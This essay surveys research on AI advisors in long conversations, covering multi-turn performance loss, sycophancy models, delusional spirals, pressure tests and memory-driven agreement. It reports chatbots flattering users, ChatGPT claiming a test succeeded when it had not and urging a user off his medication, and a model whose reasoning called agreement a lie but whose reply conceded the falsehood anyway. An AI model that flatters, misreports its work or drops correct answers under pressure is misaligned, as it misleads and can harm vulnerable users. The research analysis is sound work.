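An advisor that asks good questions still has to combine the answers. Laban and Hayashi (2025) reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models perform much worse when they receive information over several turns than when they receive it all at once. They split 600 tasks in programming, arithmetic, summarising and similar work into pieces. One puzzle asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready, then mentions the other facts over the following turns. A model that answers before it receives the fact about melting will give three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

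All 15 models scored worse when the details arrived gradually, by 39% on average. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then keep their first answer when new facts contradicted it. Their best attempts at a task were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between good and bad attempts at it more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

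When the user restated all the facts at the end, GPT-4o recovered about half of what it had lost on four of the tasks. But nobody knows in advance which turn of a real conversation will be the last, and restating the facts so far at every turn helped less. The simulated user was also unusually cooperative because it eventually revealed every relevant fact, which the patients in the Oxford experiment did not do.

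Models from 2026 do better but still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test and found a drop of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Stronger models released since then may have reduced the drop further. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the five models when it received all the information at once, but its score still dropped more than Luna's, so a model's score on complete questions is a poor guide to how well it will do in a conversation.

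Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies contributed to the problem. They took 237 conversations that had ended badly, replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", and let the model continue. In 64% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were luck, since running a model again can change its answer, but in a check on one of the models, the edits helped more than rerunning it. Deleting everything the model had written helped greatly on tasks that involved calling software tools but made results on programming tasks worse, presumably because it also removed good work.

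Patients' follow-up questions pose a similar difficulty. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on the opening question and 59 on the second follow-up, though follow-up questions may simply be harder. Document search improved answers in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), but models still did worse when the question arrived in pieces, partly because the search then returned different documents.

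Training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to wait for the details before answering. This raised its accuracy from 45% to 72% in conversations where the details arrived gradually. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from how developers train models to behave, which they can change.

### Five steps and a house by a river

A fact is easier to miss when a decision involves several fields. Suppose a woman wants to buy a house near a river and live there for thirty years. Similar houses up the hill cost £25,000 more, and she asks an AI advisor whether the cheaper house is a bargain. The answer depends on hydrology, building costs, insurance and what she remembers about the street. The example below uses invented figures to show how a conversation could combine this knowledge in five steps.

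She and the advisor first state the question in terms that all the fields share. To a hydrologist, a flood may mean that the river has passed a certain level. To an insurer it means a claim, and to a builder, water under the floorboards. They settle on asking how often she should expect water on the ground floor over thirty years, and what it would cost her.

Next they take the evidence from each field, along with how far they can trust it. The official flood map puts the risk at 1% a year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in thirty years is

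$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%.$$

A builder estimates that each flood would do £40,000 of damage, and the only insurer willing to cover the house excludes floods. If the map is right, the buyer should expect 0.3 floods, costing £12,000, and the house looks like a bargain. But the map may be out of date, and the advisor thinks there is a 90% chance that it is right and a 10% chance that the true risk is 5% a year.

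The woman has lived nearby for ten years and remembers water getting into these houses twice. This is private information, and she may not mention it, because an anecdote seems a weak thing to set against an official map. In fact it is strong evidence. Two floods in ten years are about 18 times as likely if the yearly risk is 5% as they are if it is 1%:

$$\frac{0.05^2\times 0.95^8}{0.01^2\times 0.99^8}\approx 18.$$

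The odds have moved from nine to one in favour of the map's figure to two to one against it. The chance of at least one flood in thirty years rises from 26% to 61%, and the expected cost rises to £44,000. Before relying on her memory this heavily, it is worth asking whether she is counting water in the road, or a flood from fifteen years ago that feels more recent.

The third step is to check whether any sources share an origin. The seller's survey and the mortgage lender's report both describe the flood risk as low. If both descriptions come from the official map, they count as one piece of evidence. If the advisor instead treats them as two independent findings, each favouring the lower risk by nine to one, the odds in favour of the 1% risk start at 81 to one. The woman's memory lowers them only to 4.5 to one. The expected cost falls to £21,000, which is less than the discount, so she buys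 the house.

| Evidence | Chance of a flood in 30 years | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The map, taken as certain | 26% | £12,000 |
| The map, with a 10% chance that the risk is really 5% a year | 31% | £17,000 |
| The map and her memory of two floods | 61% | £44,000 |
| The same, but with the map counted twice | 36% | £21,000 |

Now they have to reconcile the map's figure of 1% a year with her memory of two floods in ten years. It is better to look for an explanation that fits both than to split the difference, which would give about 10%, a figure nobody has much reason to believe. A new housing estate upstream may have covered fields that used to absorb the rain, in which case the old figure no longer applies. Or both floods may have come from a blocked drain that the council has since repaired, in which case 1% is about right.

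Finally, they identify the step that the conclusion depends on most. The builder's estimate would have to fall from £40,000 to under £23,000 for the house to be a bargain again. The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumption about the map. If their initial confidence in it should have been 99% instead of 90%, the expected cost would be only about £19,000, even with her two floods. So she would learn more from the council's flood records than from a second builder.

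It is hard to say how well AI advisors do this kind of work, because good tests of it are scarce. One of the question sets that Wen and colleagues used covers 75 fields, but a model could do well on it without combining two fields in any one answer. Their results suggest that if the woman asks only whether houses near rivers are a good buy, a research agent may well write her a properly cited report without asking which river she means or whether she has ever seen it flood.

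### Trust that carries over

If the woman is an accountant, she will notice a mistake in the mortgage calculation, but she can't judge the hydrology. She might naturally test the advisor on mortgages and, if it does well, believe what it tells her about rivers.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) looked for this kind of spillover. In the study, 240 Americans worked with what appeared to be one AI assistant on three tasks, in varying order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Before each trial, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right and chose whether to let it answer for them. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates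 3 to 4 points higher, and the more accurate they thought the AI was, the more often they let it answer.

Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational response. This seems too strict, because being good at one task is usually some evidence that a system is competent at others, though it is hard to know how much. In this experiment the AI was best at pictures and worst at grammar, so anyone who saw the pictures first had good reason to be impressed and was then likely to expect too much of its grammar.

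Unlike the accountant, who gets no feedback about rivers, the participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they could correct themselves. They did so about half as fast as they would have by following Bayes' rule.

Reading the answer carefully may not help her much either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. Laypeople even tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians had rated them more accurate and complete. The groups were very small, but the result fits the Oxford finding that users struggled to tell good advice from bad. The accountant would do better to look for things she can check without knowing hydrology, such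 as when the flood map was last updated.

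## How can a conversation make a false belief stronger?

Like the accountant with the river, Allan Brooks was poorly placed to judge his subject, so he kept asking the advisor whether it was right. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report based on his transcript, describes his case. In May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He then remarked that current models of the world seemed too flat for a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks and 300 hours, he and the chatbot developed a supposed new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. ChatGPT wrote real programs to test the idea, and when they made little progress, it reported a success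 that had not happened. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and was reassured every time. He wrote to security agencies and experts, and when almost none replied, ChatGPT told him his findings were too serious for them to answer. Finally, he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

The New York Times article *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes how Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, began discussing with ChatGPT whether the world is a computer simulation. Within about a week, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. ChatGPT advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see little of other people, and he did. When he later accused it of lying, it produced a confession and a new mission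 to expose the deception, and he believed this too.

It is hard to say how much of this the chatbot caused. Torres had just been through a difficult breakup and was already taking ketamine, though he and his mother said he had no relevant history of mental illness. Brooks used cannabis, and used more as his stress grew. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, while his own therapist thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Brooks is now suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). Responding to the opening line of the Torres report, the technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected that it had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. He seems right about where the delusions came from, but a belief can start elsewhere and still need the conversation to grow.

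The journalists gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each for the next reply. No matter where in the conversation they started, both models encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. But Gemini had dismissed the same theory when Brooks presented it in a new chat. The earlier conversation probably explains the difference, although Brooks also worded his account differently and may have used another version of Gemini.

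Collecting more cases doesn't establish cause. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but their definition included summarising what the user had just said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. All 19 logs showed signs of delusion, so the study had no comparison group.

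### A perfectly rational user

A simulation can include the missing comparison. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sycophancy could mislead somebody who makes no mistakes in reasoning. Their user discusses a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The truth is that they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

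1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The advisor privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Each fact independently has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The advisor replies with one fact. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, which means that it picks one of the two at random and reports it correctly. With probability π it is sycophantic, and picks whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. A *fabricating* advisor may invent this fact, while a *factual* one has to choose between the two it drew.
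4. The user revises her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate π runs from 0, for an advisor that is always impartial, to 1. For the revision in step 4, write $p_t(H)$ for the user's belief in answer $H$ before the reply $\rho$, and $D$ for a pair of facts that the advisor might have drawn. Then

$$p_{t+1}(H)\;\propto\; p_t(H)\sum_{D} p'(\rho\mid D)\,p(D\mid H),$$

where $p'$ is the user's own assumption about how the advisor chooses its replies. A *naive* user assumes that it is always impartial. An *informed* user knows exactly how a sycophantic advisor works but doesn't know π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and learns about π and the vaccines together.

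Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the falsehood ever reached 99%, even if she recovered later.

For the naive user, the arithmetic is simple. A fact that supports the falsehood is 3/5 likely if the falsehood is true and 2/5 likely if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. The first takes her from 50% to 60%, the second to 69% and the third to 77%. A fact on the other side divides the odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Twelve net confirmations give odds of

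$$1.5^{12}\approx 130 \text{ to } 1,$$

or 99.2%. Eleven leave her just short, at 98.9%.

### How true facts can mislead

A factual advisor can't invent anything, but having two facts to choose from is enough. When the user voices the falsehood, an impartial advisor supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can support it unless both facts favour the truth, so it succeeds

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{5}\right)^2 = 64\%$$

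of the time. When she voices the truth, it finds support 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the impartial advisor.

Sycophancy does no harm at first. A user who is 50% sure of a falsehood voices it as often as she voices the truth. An always-sycophantic factual advisor gives her a fact supporting the falsehood in 64% of the rounds where she voices it and 16% of the rounds where she voices the truth. The average is 40%, the same as with an impartial advisor. But if a few early facts happen to favour the falsehood, she voices it more often and hears more in its favour. Once she is more than about 71% sure of it, which takes three more facts for it than against it, most of the replies support it. If the conversation could go on for ever, a user who started at 50% would have about a 15% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood at some point, compared with 0.8% with an impartial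 advisor. The other users mostly reach the truth, and do so sooner than they would with an impartial advisor.

The turning point depends on π, the rate at which the advisor is sycophantic. If the factual advisor is sycophantic half the time, the user has to be about 92% sure of the falsehood before most replies support it. If the rate is below about 42%, there is no turning point, and a spiral needs a long run of replies that happen to support the falsehood. With a fabricating advisor at π = 0.5, the turning point drops to 60%, which the user reaches after a single confirming reply.

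The simulations gave these results for the four combinations:

| User | Advisor | How often the user spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Almost never at π = 0, rising to half of all conversations at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | Less often, but the rate still rises with π |
| Informed | Fabricating | Far less often; above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, with the rate falling from 0.6 |
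| Informed | Factual | Less often than the naive user, but the rate rises with π and is above the baseline from 0.2 |

The naive user's rate stops at half because a fabricating advisor at π = 1 gives her no information about the world, so she is as likely to become sure of the truth as of the falsehood. To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of invention, Chandra and colleagues also simulated an advisor that made up facts at random, whatever the user thought. The naive user sometimes spiralled with this advisor too, but less often than with the sycophantic one at every π above zero, so the feedback from her opinions to the advisor's replies adds to the risk from invention alone.

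### Why moderate sycophancy can be worse

When the advisor fabricates, the informed user is safer with an extreme flatterer than with a moderate one. At π = 1, the advisor agrees with everything she says, even when she reverses herself. She soon works out that its replies contain no information, and stays near 50%. At π = 0.5, half the replies are honest and some of them contradict her. She correctly concludes that the advisor is worth listening to, so an unlucky run of agreement can mislead her.

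Suppose she knew that π was 0.5. The advisor would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 70% of the time if she were wrong, so each agreement would multiply her odds by only 8/7. The first would raise her confidence from 50% to 53%, and she would need 35 in a row to reach 99%. A disagreement would still count in full, because a fabricating sycophant never disagrees, and would lower her confidence from 50% to 40%. An informed user should therefore give a disagreement about three times as much weight as an agreement.

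At high π, an informed user spirals more often with a factual advisor than with a fabricating one, while the reverse is true for a naive user. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because the informed user finds selected facts harder to recognise as flattery than invented ones. The factual advisor sometimes has no agreeable fact to offer and has to contradict her, as an honest advisor would.

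Even so, the informed user's risk must be small. Her beliefs about the advisor are correct except that she doesn't know the value of π, so her confidence is calibrated across all the values she considers possible. When she reaches 99%, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Since truth and falsehood were equally likely at the start, no more than about one informed user in a hundred can be led to 99% confidence in the falsehood, averaged over all values of π. Chandra and colleagues are right that some risk remains, as it does for the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, and that a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. But the high rates in the paper are for the naive user, who reasons ideally but has a badly wrong belief about the advisor.

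*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a more hopeful result. In this model, the advisor shifts its message in the direction each user already leans. A rational user knows the average shift and subtracts it, so on average the advice still brings people on opposite sides closer together. Users who underestimate the shift converge less, and an advisor that is more sycophantic than expected misleads even rational users.

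It is unclear how many real users are informed in this sense. Torres suspected ChatGPT and confronted it, then believed its confession. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. To match the informed user in the model, a person must also discount each reply by exactly the right amount after learning that the advisor flatters.

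### What the model leaves out

Some of the simplifications make the modelled user safer than a real one. She voices her less favoured opinion fairly often, which lets her catch the fabricating advisor agreeing with both sides. Most people would keep stating the view they think more likely, so they would get more agreement with it and fewer chances to notice that the advisor agrees with everything. The advisor also doesn't adapt as the conversation goes on, because it responds only to the latest opinion.

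In real spirals, the chatbot's earlier replies seem to matter a great deal. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs from the same 19 people to predict which messages would endorse a delusion. The predictions were much better when they accounted for the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion again, and multiplied the odds that the user would endorse one by about one and a half. These figures show only how well some messages predict others, so they can't rule out a common cause such as a developing manic episode. But if they are roughly right, an advisor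 could keep a spiral going by staying consistent with its earlier replies, even if its tendency to seek the user's approval was removed.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models can be sycophantic without seeking approval, because they rightly treat a user's claim as evidence but give it too much weight. The models deferred to users even when no approval was at stake, and they also revised their answers in response to claims attributed to outside sources. On this account, the advisor's belief shifts along with the user's during the conversation, and training it to defer less may also make it worse at learning from what the user tells it.

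The way users check answers can encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its advisor to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe. If users instead spot-check at a constant rate, the company does best by exaggerating, which pushes answers away from what users expect.

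The lack of outside evidence makes the simulated user more vulnerable than a real one, who can talk to friends or read a book. How much outside evidence helps depends on its strength as well as its quantity. For a naive user who is almost certain of the falsehood and has an always-sycophantic factual advisor, 64 of every 100 replies support the falsehood and 36 support the truth, a net of 28 for the falsehood. A hundred independent facts of the same strength would give a net of only 20 for the truth, so she would need about 140 of them to cancel 100 replies. Torres was talking to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, which left too little time for that much outside reading.

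But one strong piece of evidence can correct a false belief when many weak ones can't. If it favours the truth by 130 to 1, it undoes twelve net confirmations. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which models the user's belief as having two stable states, likewise finds that strong and genuine outside information can flip an entrenched false belief back. Gemini's verdict had roughly this effect on Brooks. The experts' silence should also have weakened his belief somewhat, but he told ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT presented it as further confirmation. The model doesn't capture this, because its advisor never interprets the outside evidence.

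The restriction to two answers is harder to assess. The idea that Brooks had broken the world's encryption emerged during the conversation. A model in which the user can only become more or less sure of a given claim can't show how a vague remark about physics turns into plans for a levitation machine.

### A rule about three numbers

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a rational user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis, which can be anything, and receives examples drawn as if it were true. She believes the examples were drawn from the real world. Suppose 30 out of 100 such users start with the right idea. Batista and Griffiths prove that the examples don't change this share on average, because each user receives evidence based on what she already thinks. But each user becomes steadily surer, so after many rounds all 100 are confident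 and about 70 of them are wrong.

The experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, though many people guess something like "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, the 557 participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. They were randomly assigned to five groups. The first group's chatbot had instructions to confirm their hypothesis, for example by offering 8, 10, 12. The second group got sequences that contradicted their hypothesis, such as 2, 8, 14, and the third got sequences from a prepared list of random even numbers. The fourth group's chatbot had instructions to be warm and validating, and the fifth group's had no special instructions.

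| Sequences or chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicting the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The validating chatbot came in between, with 11.8% of its users finding the rule. So a flattering tone may matter less than the choice of examples, though the difference from the ordinary chatbot was small. The confirming chatbot closely resembled the factual sycophant in the simulation, because it showed users only sequences that satisfied the true rule. These users became more confident in rules that were mostly wrong.

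The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be chance. The fivefold gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is much clearer, although people dropped out more often when they received random sequences. In the random group, 16% failed to give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, perhaps because being wrong is discouraging. The task lasted about five minutes, and nobody had any stake in the answer. The ordinary chatbot also may not have been trying to please. It may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request for examples, which would be reasonable in many other conversations.

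### Many users and one advisor

The same loop can occur across a whole population if models learn from what people say and people learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of N − 1 users who each repeatedly take noisy measurements of some quantity. One AI advisor forms its estimate from all their stated beliefs and reports it to them. The advisor gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the advisor's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means taking the belief at face value. Neither the advisor nor the users correct for the resulting double counting.

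Each time old evidence makes the trip from the users to the advisor and back, its weight is multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this product is below 1, the recycled evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence and the group locks in to a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. With a single user, this happens only if the user or the advisor gives the other's opinion more than its face value. Real people may give less weight to an advisor that speaks for millions. Fact-checking and skills that models don't learn from users also make lock-in less likely.

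Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, and had them consult an advisor that summarised their views. Opinion ended up near one extreme on each of four topics taken from online debates. Evidence from real use is weaker. In a year of conversations with older GPT models, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages shrank among GPT-4 users but grew among GPT-3.5 users. The range tended to fall faster after a new model version arrived. The researchers also followed individual heavy users and found drops on all six of their measures, but only two were statistically significant. They don't yet know what caused the drops, and a narrower range of ideas could also mean that people were abandoning mistakes.

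## Do AI advisors hold to the evidence as a conversation grows longer?

In the vaccine simulation, the advisor's sycophancy rate, π, stayed the same from the first round to the last. A real advisor might become more agreeable as a conversation goes on, or a long conversation might just give it more chances to slip. It also matters what makes it change its answer. Suppose an advisor tells a woman that antibiotics won't help her cough because it is probably viral. Any of these might lead it to say the opposite later:

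- She sends a test result that shows a bacterial infection.
- She insists for the fifth time, close to tears, that she knows her own body.
- They spend forty turns on her bad experiences with doctors, and she asks again.
- She opens a new chat a month later, and the system's persistent memory notes that she believes antibiotics cure her coughs.

Only the test result is a good reason. A long conversation or a stored note may also contain evidence, but then the advisor should weigh that evidence, not the length of the conversation or the fact that the system stored the note.

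Researchers separate these causes by asking a question twice and controlling what comes in between. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models either pressure from a user, who named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, or a reference note that supported the right answer. On average, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when it saw the note. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.1% and 53.7%. Most of the models gave too much weight to a user's doubts, but all four corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same note as her own opinion.

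### Twenty-five turns of pressure

Seeing what happens when a user keeps pushing takes more than two turns. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who is certain of something false and never gives in. After each reply, the simulated user picks one of 24 tactics, such as claiming that everybody knows it, and writes a new one-sentence challenge. A judge model scores how firmly the advisor still holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, called a collapse, means the advisor states the falsehood in its own voice as a general truth. Vague or partial concessions don't count as a collapse. The conversation ends at a collapse or after 25 turns.

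Tang and colleagues used 100 questions that rest on a factual mistake and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. The table shows how often four commercial models had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

| Model | Factual mistakes, turn 5 | Factual mistakes, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
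| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the factual columns include two to eight questions that it answered wrong before any pressure. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist pressure better on stereotypes because safety training penalises endorsing them, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact against someone who keeps disputing it.

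A five-turn test misses many failures, but continued pressure didn't generally become more effective. GPT-5.6 Terra gave up its answers to 25 factual questions in the first five turns, 20 in the next five, and only 20 in the last fifteen, perhaps because the remaining answers were the ones it was most confident in. Gemini 3.1 Pro did get worse for a while. It kept its answers to 49 questions through turn 5, then gave up 42 of them by turn 10.

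Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which offers a clue to whether the user persuaded them. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights use sensors in the road to weigh cars. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal. It still held firmly to this at turn 9 but agreed with the user at turn 12. Its reasoning for turn 12 described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

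When DeepSeek and Gemini collapsed on a factual question, their reasoning still contained the correct position 83% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, it did half the time. These figures include questions that a model got wrong from the start, so the share may be higher for right answers that a model later abandoned. On stereotypes, the figures ranged from 65% to 87%. A model can mention a fact that it has come to doubt, so some of these cases may be real changes of view. But most look like concessions, and teaching the model more facts would not prevent those.

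Few real users would argue for 25 turns with a new argument each time. When a short fixed script replaced the adaptive user, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested, but it also played the user and judged the replies. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

### Warmth and character

In SPINE, emotional appeals weakened the advisor's position most often, on 44% of the turns in which the user made one, compared with 22% for plain disagreement and 20% for faulty logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits an earlier experiment on tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models on replies rewritten under instructions to reassure users, use caring language,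 validate users' feelings and keep every factual detail the same. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, the warmer models were still significantly more likely to validate users' false beliefs, particularly when users expressed emotion. An advisor can apparently learn to agree with users from examples that contain no added errors.

An advisor's manner can also shift during a conversation, without any further training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), from research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to its default character, the helpful assistant. Deliberate prompting can push a model away from this character, and the model can also drift away in certain kinds of natural conversation, which is called persona drift. A drifting advisor may still have its facts right, but any caution that developers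 trained into the assistant character could weaken.

### What builds up in the context

Arguments and reading material can change a model's answers even if nobody is upset. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position before and after a task. To test persuasion, they had two models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. To test exposure without a debate partner, they had a model read long political texts or research a topic online.

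After the debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model used a specific persuasion technique, such as appealing to empathy or supplying information, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7%. Reading had less effect, changing 27.2% of Grok 4's political positions and 13.5% of GPT-5's. Online research barely changed GPT-5's positions (1.7%).

These numbers don't measure error, because a moral dilemma may have no agreed answer and a good argument ought to change some positions. Geng and colleagues also looked at the models' actions, such as which tool they chose for a task. During attempts to persuade the models, their stated positions mostly shifted early, while their choices of action kept shifting over ten rounds. An advisor's stated opinion may therefore look settled while its recommendations are still changing. The models are from 2025, and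 newer ones may be steadier.

A user might try to prevent drift with a standing instruction, such as "always give the strongest objection." Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested how well models follow rules of this general kind. Each conversation starts with one rule, for example that every answer must have exactly three bullet points, and continues with ordinary requests that make the rule easy to break. Across seven models, 79 of 875 replies broke the rule. In 70 of these cases, the model could still state the rule when asked in a copy of the conversation.

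Conversation length explains little of this, at least over a dozen turns. Average success was 91% at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The other six models still followed rules about numbers, format and logic 90% of the time at turn 50, compared with 94% at turn 12. At turn 50, they could recite every numerical rule but followed only 79% of them, and all five failures involved rules that required the model to count something in its own reply. So the models may have had more trouble carrying out these rules than remembering them.

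Repeating the rule just before each reply recovered 62% of the lost compliance and added 13% to the text the model had to process. But repetition can backfire when the user changes her mind. In a separate test, the models followed an outdated rule in 74% of cases when the system kept repeating it, and in none once the researchers updated the list of rules. Asking an advisor whether it remembers an instruction is a poor way to find out whether it will comply.

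### When the system takes notes

Persistent memory reduces an earlier conversation to a few notes, which can mislead a model even if the full conversation would not. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models notes about a user and then a question that called for an objective answer. In 200 of the tests, the notes included a belief or a fact about the user's identity that might lead the model to agree with her. The median failure rate on these tests was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed all of them.

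To build the tests, the researchers had an AI model write pairs of notes and questions, then used a search algorithm to vary them, favouring those that most reliably made three target models fail. They tried the top-ranked pairs on three further models, and people checked all the final items for realism. The researchers then ran each question three times and counted a failure if even one reply was bad. If a model went wrong in 70% of single replies, and the replies were independent, this rule would give a failure rate of 97%.

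The figures therefore measure how badly models do on questions selected to expose the weakness, not how often memory corrupts everyday advice. But the notes did contribute to the failures, which fell substantially when the researchers removed them. Screening the notes is hard. A strict filter that passed on only notes similar to the question cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate of failure to use a helpful note from 20% to 97%.

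Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, made a more direct comparison with a benchmark called MIST. They invented short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morals. A model then answers a question on which the misconception would lead to a wrong answer. It is given either the full conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) took from it. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without any history but in line with the misconception when given the conversation or the notes.

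On moral questions, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 5.7% with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep's notes and 41.2% with Mem0's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. Bensal and colleagues describe this as up to 40% more sycophancy, which seems to mean percentage points. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The difference may be because the moral misconceptions are norms that the user holds, and a model might read a note about her values as an instruction to answer according to them.

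The main cause of the sycophancy seems to be how the memory system extracts its notes. These systems mostly record what the user said and often drop the advisor's reply. Mem0's notes produced a sycophancy rate of about 42% on moral questions even when the advisor had challenged the user's misconception in the original conversation. When the user had accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%, because the notes included the retraction. Prose summaries produced less sycophancy than ordinary memory notes at every length tested, so brevity alone does not explain the problem.

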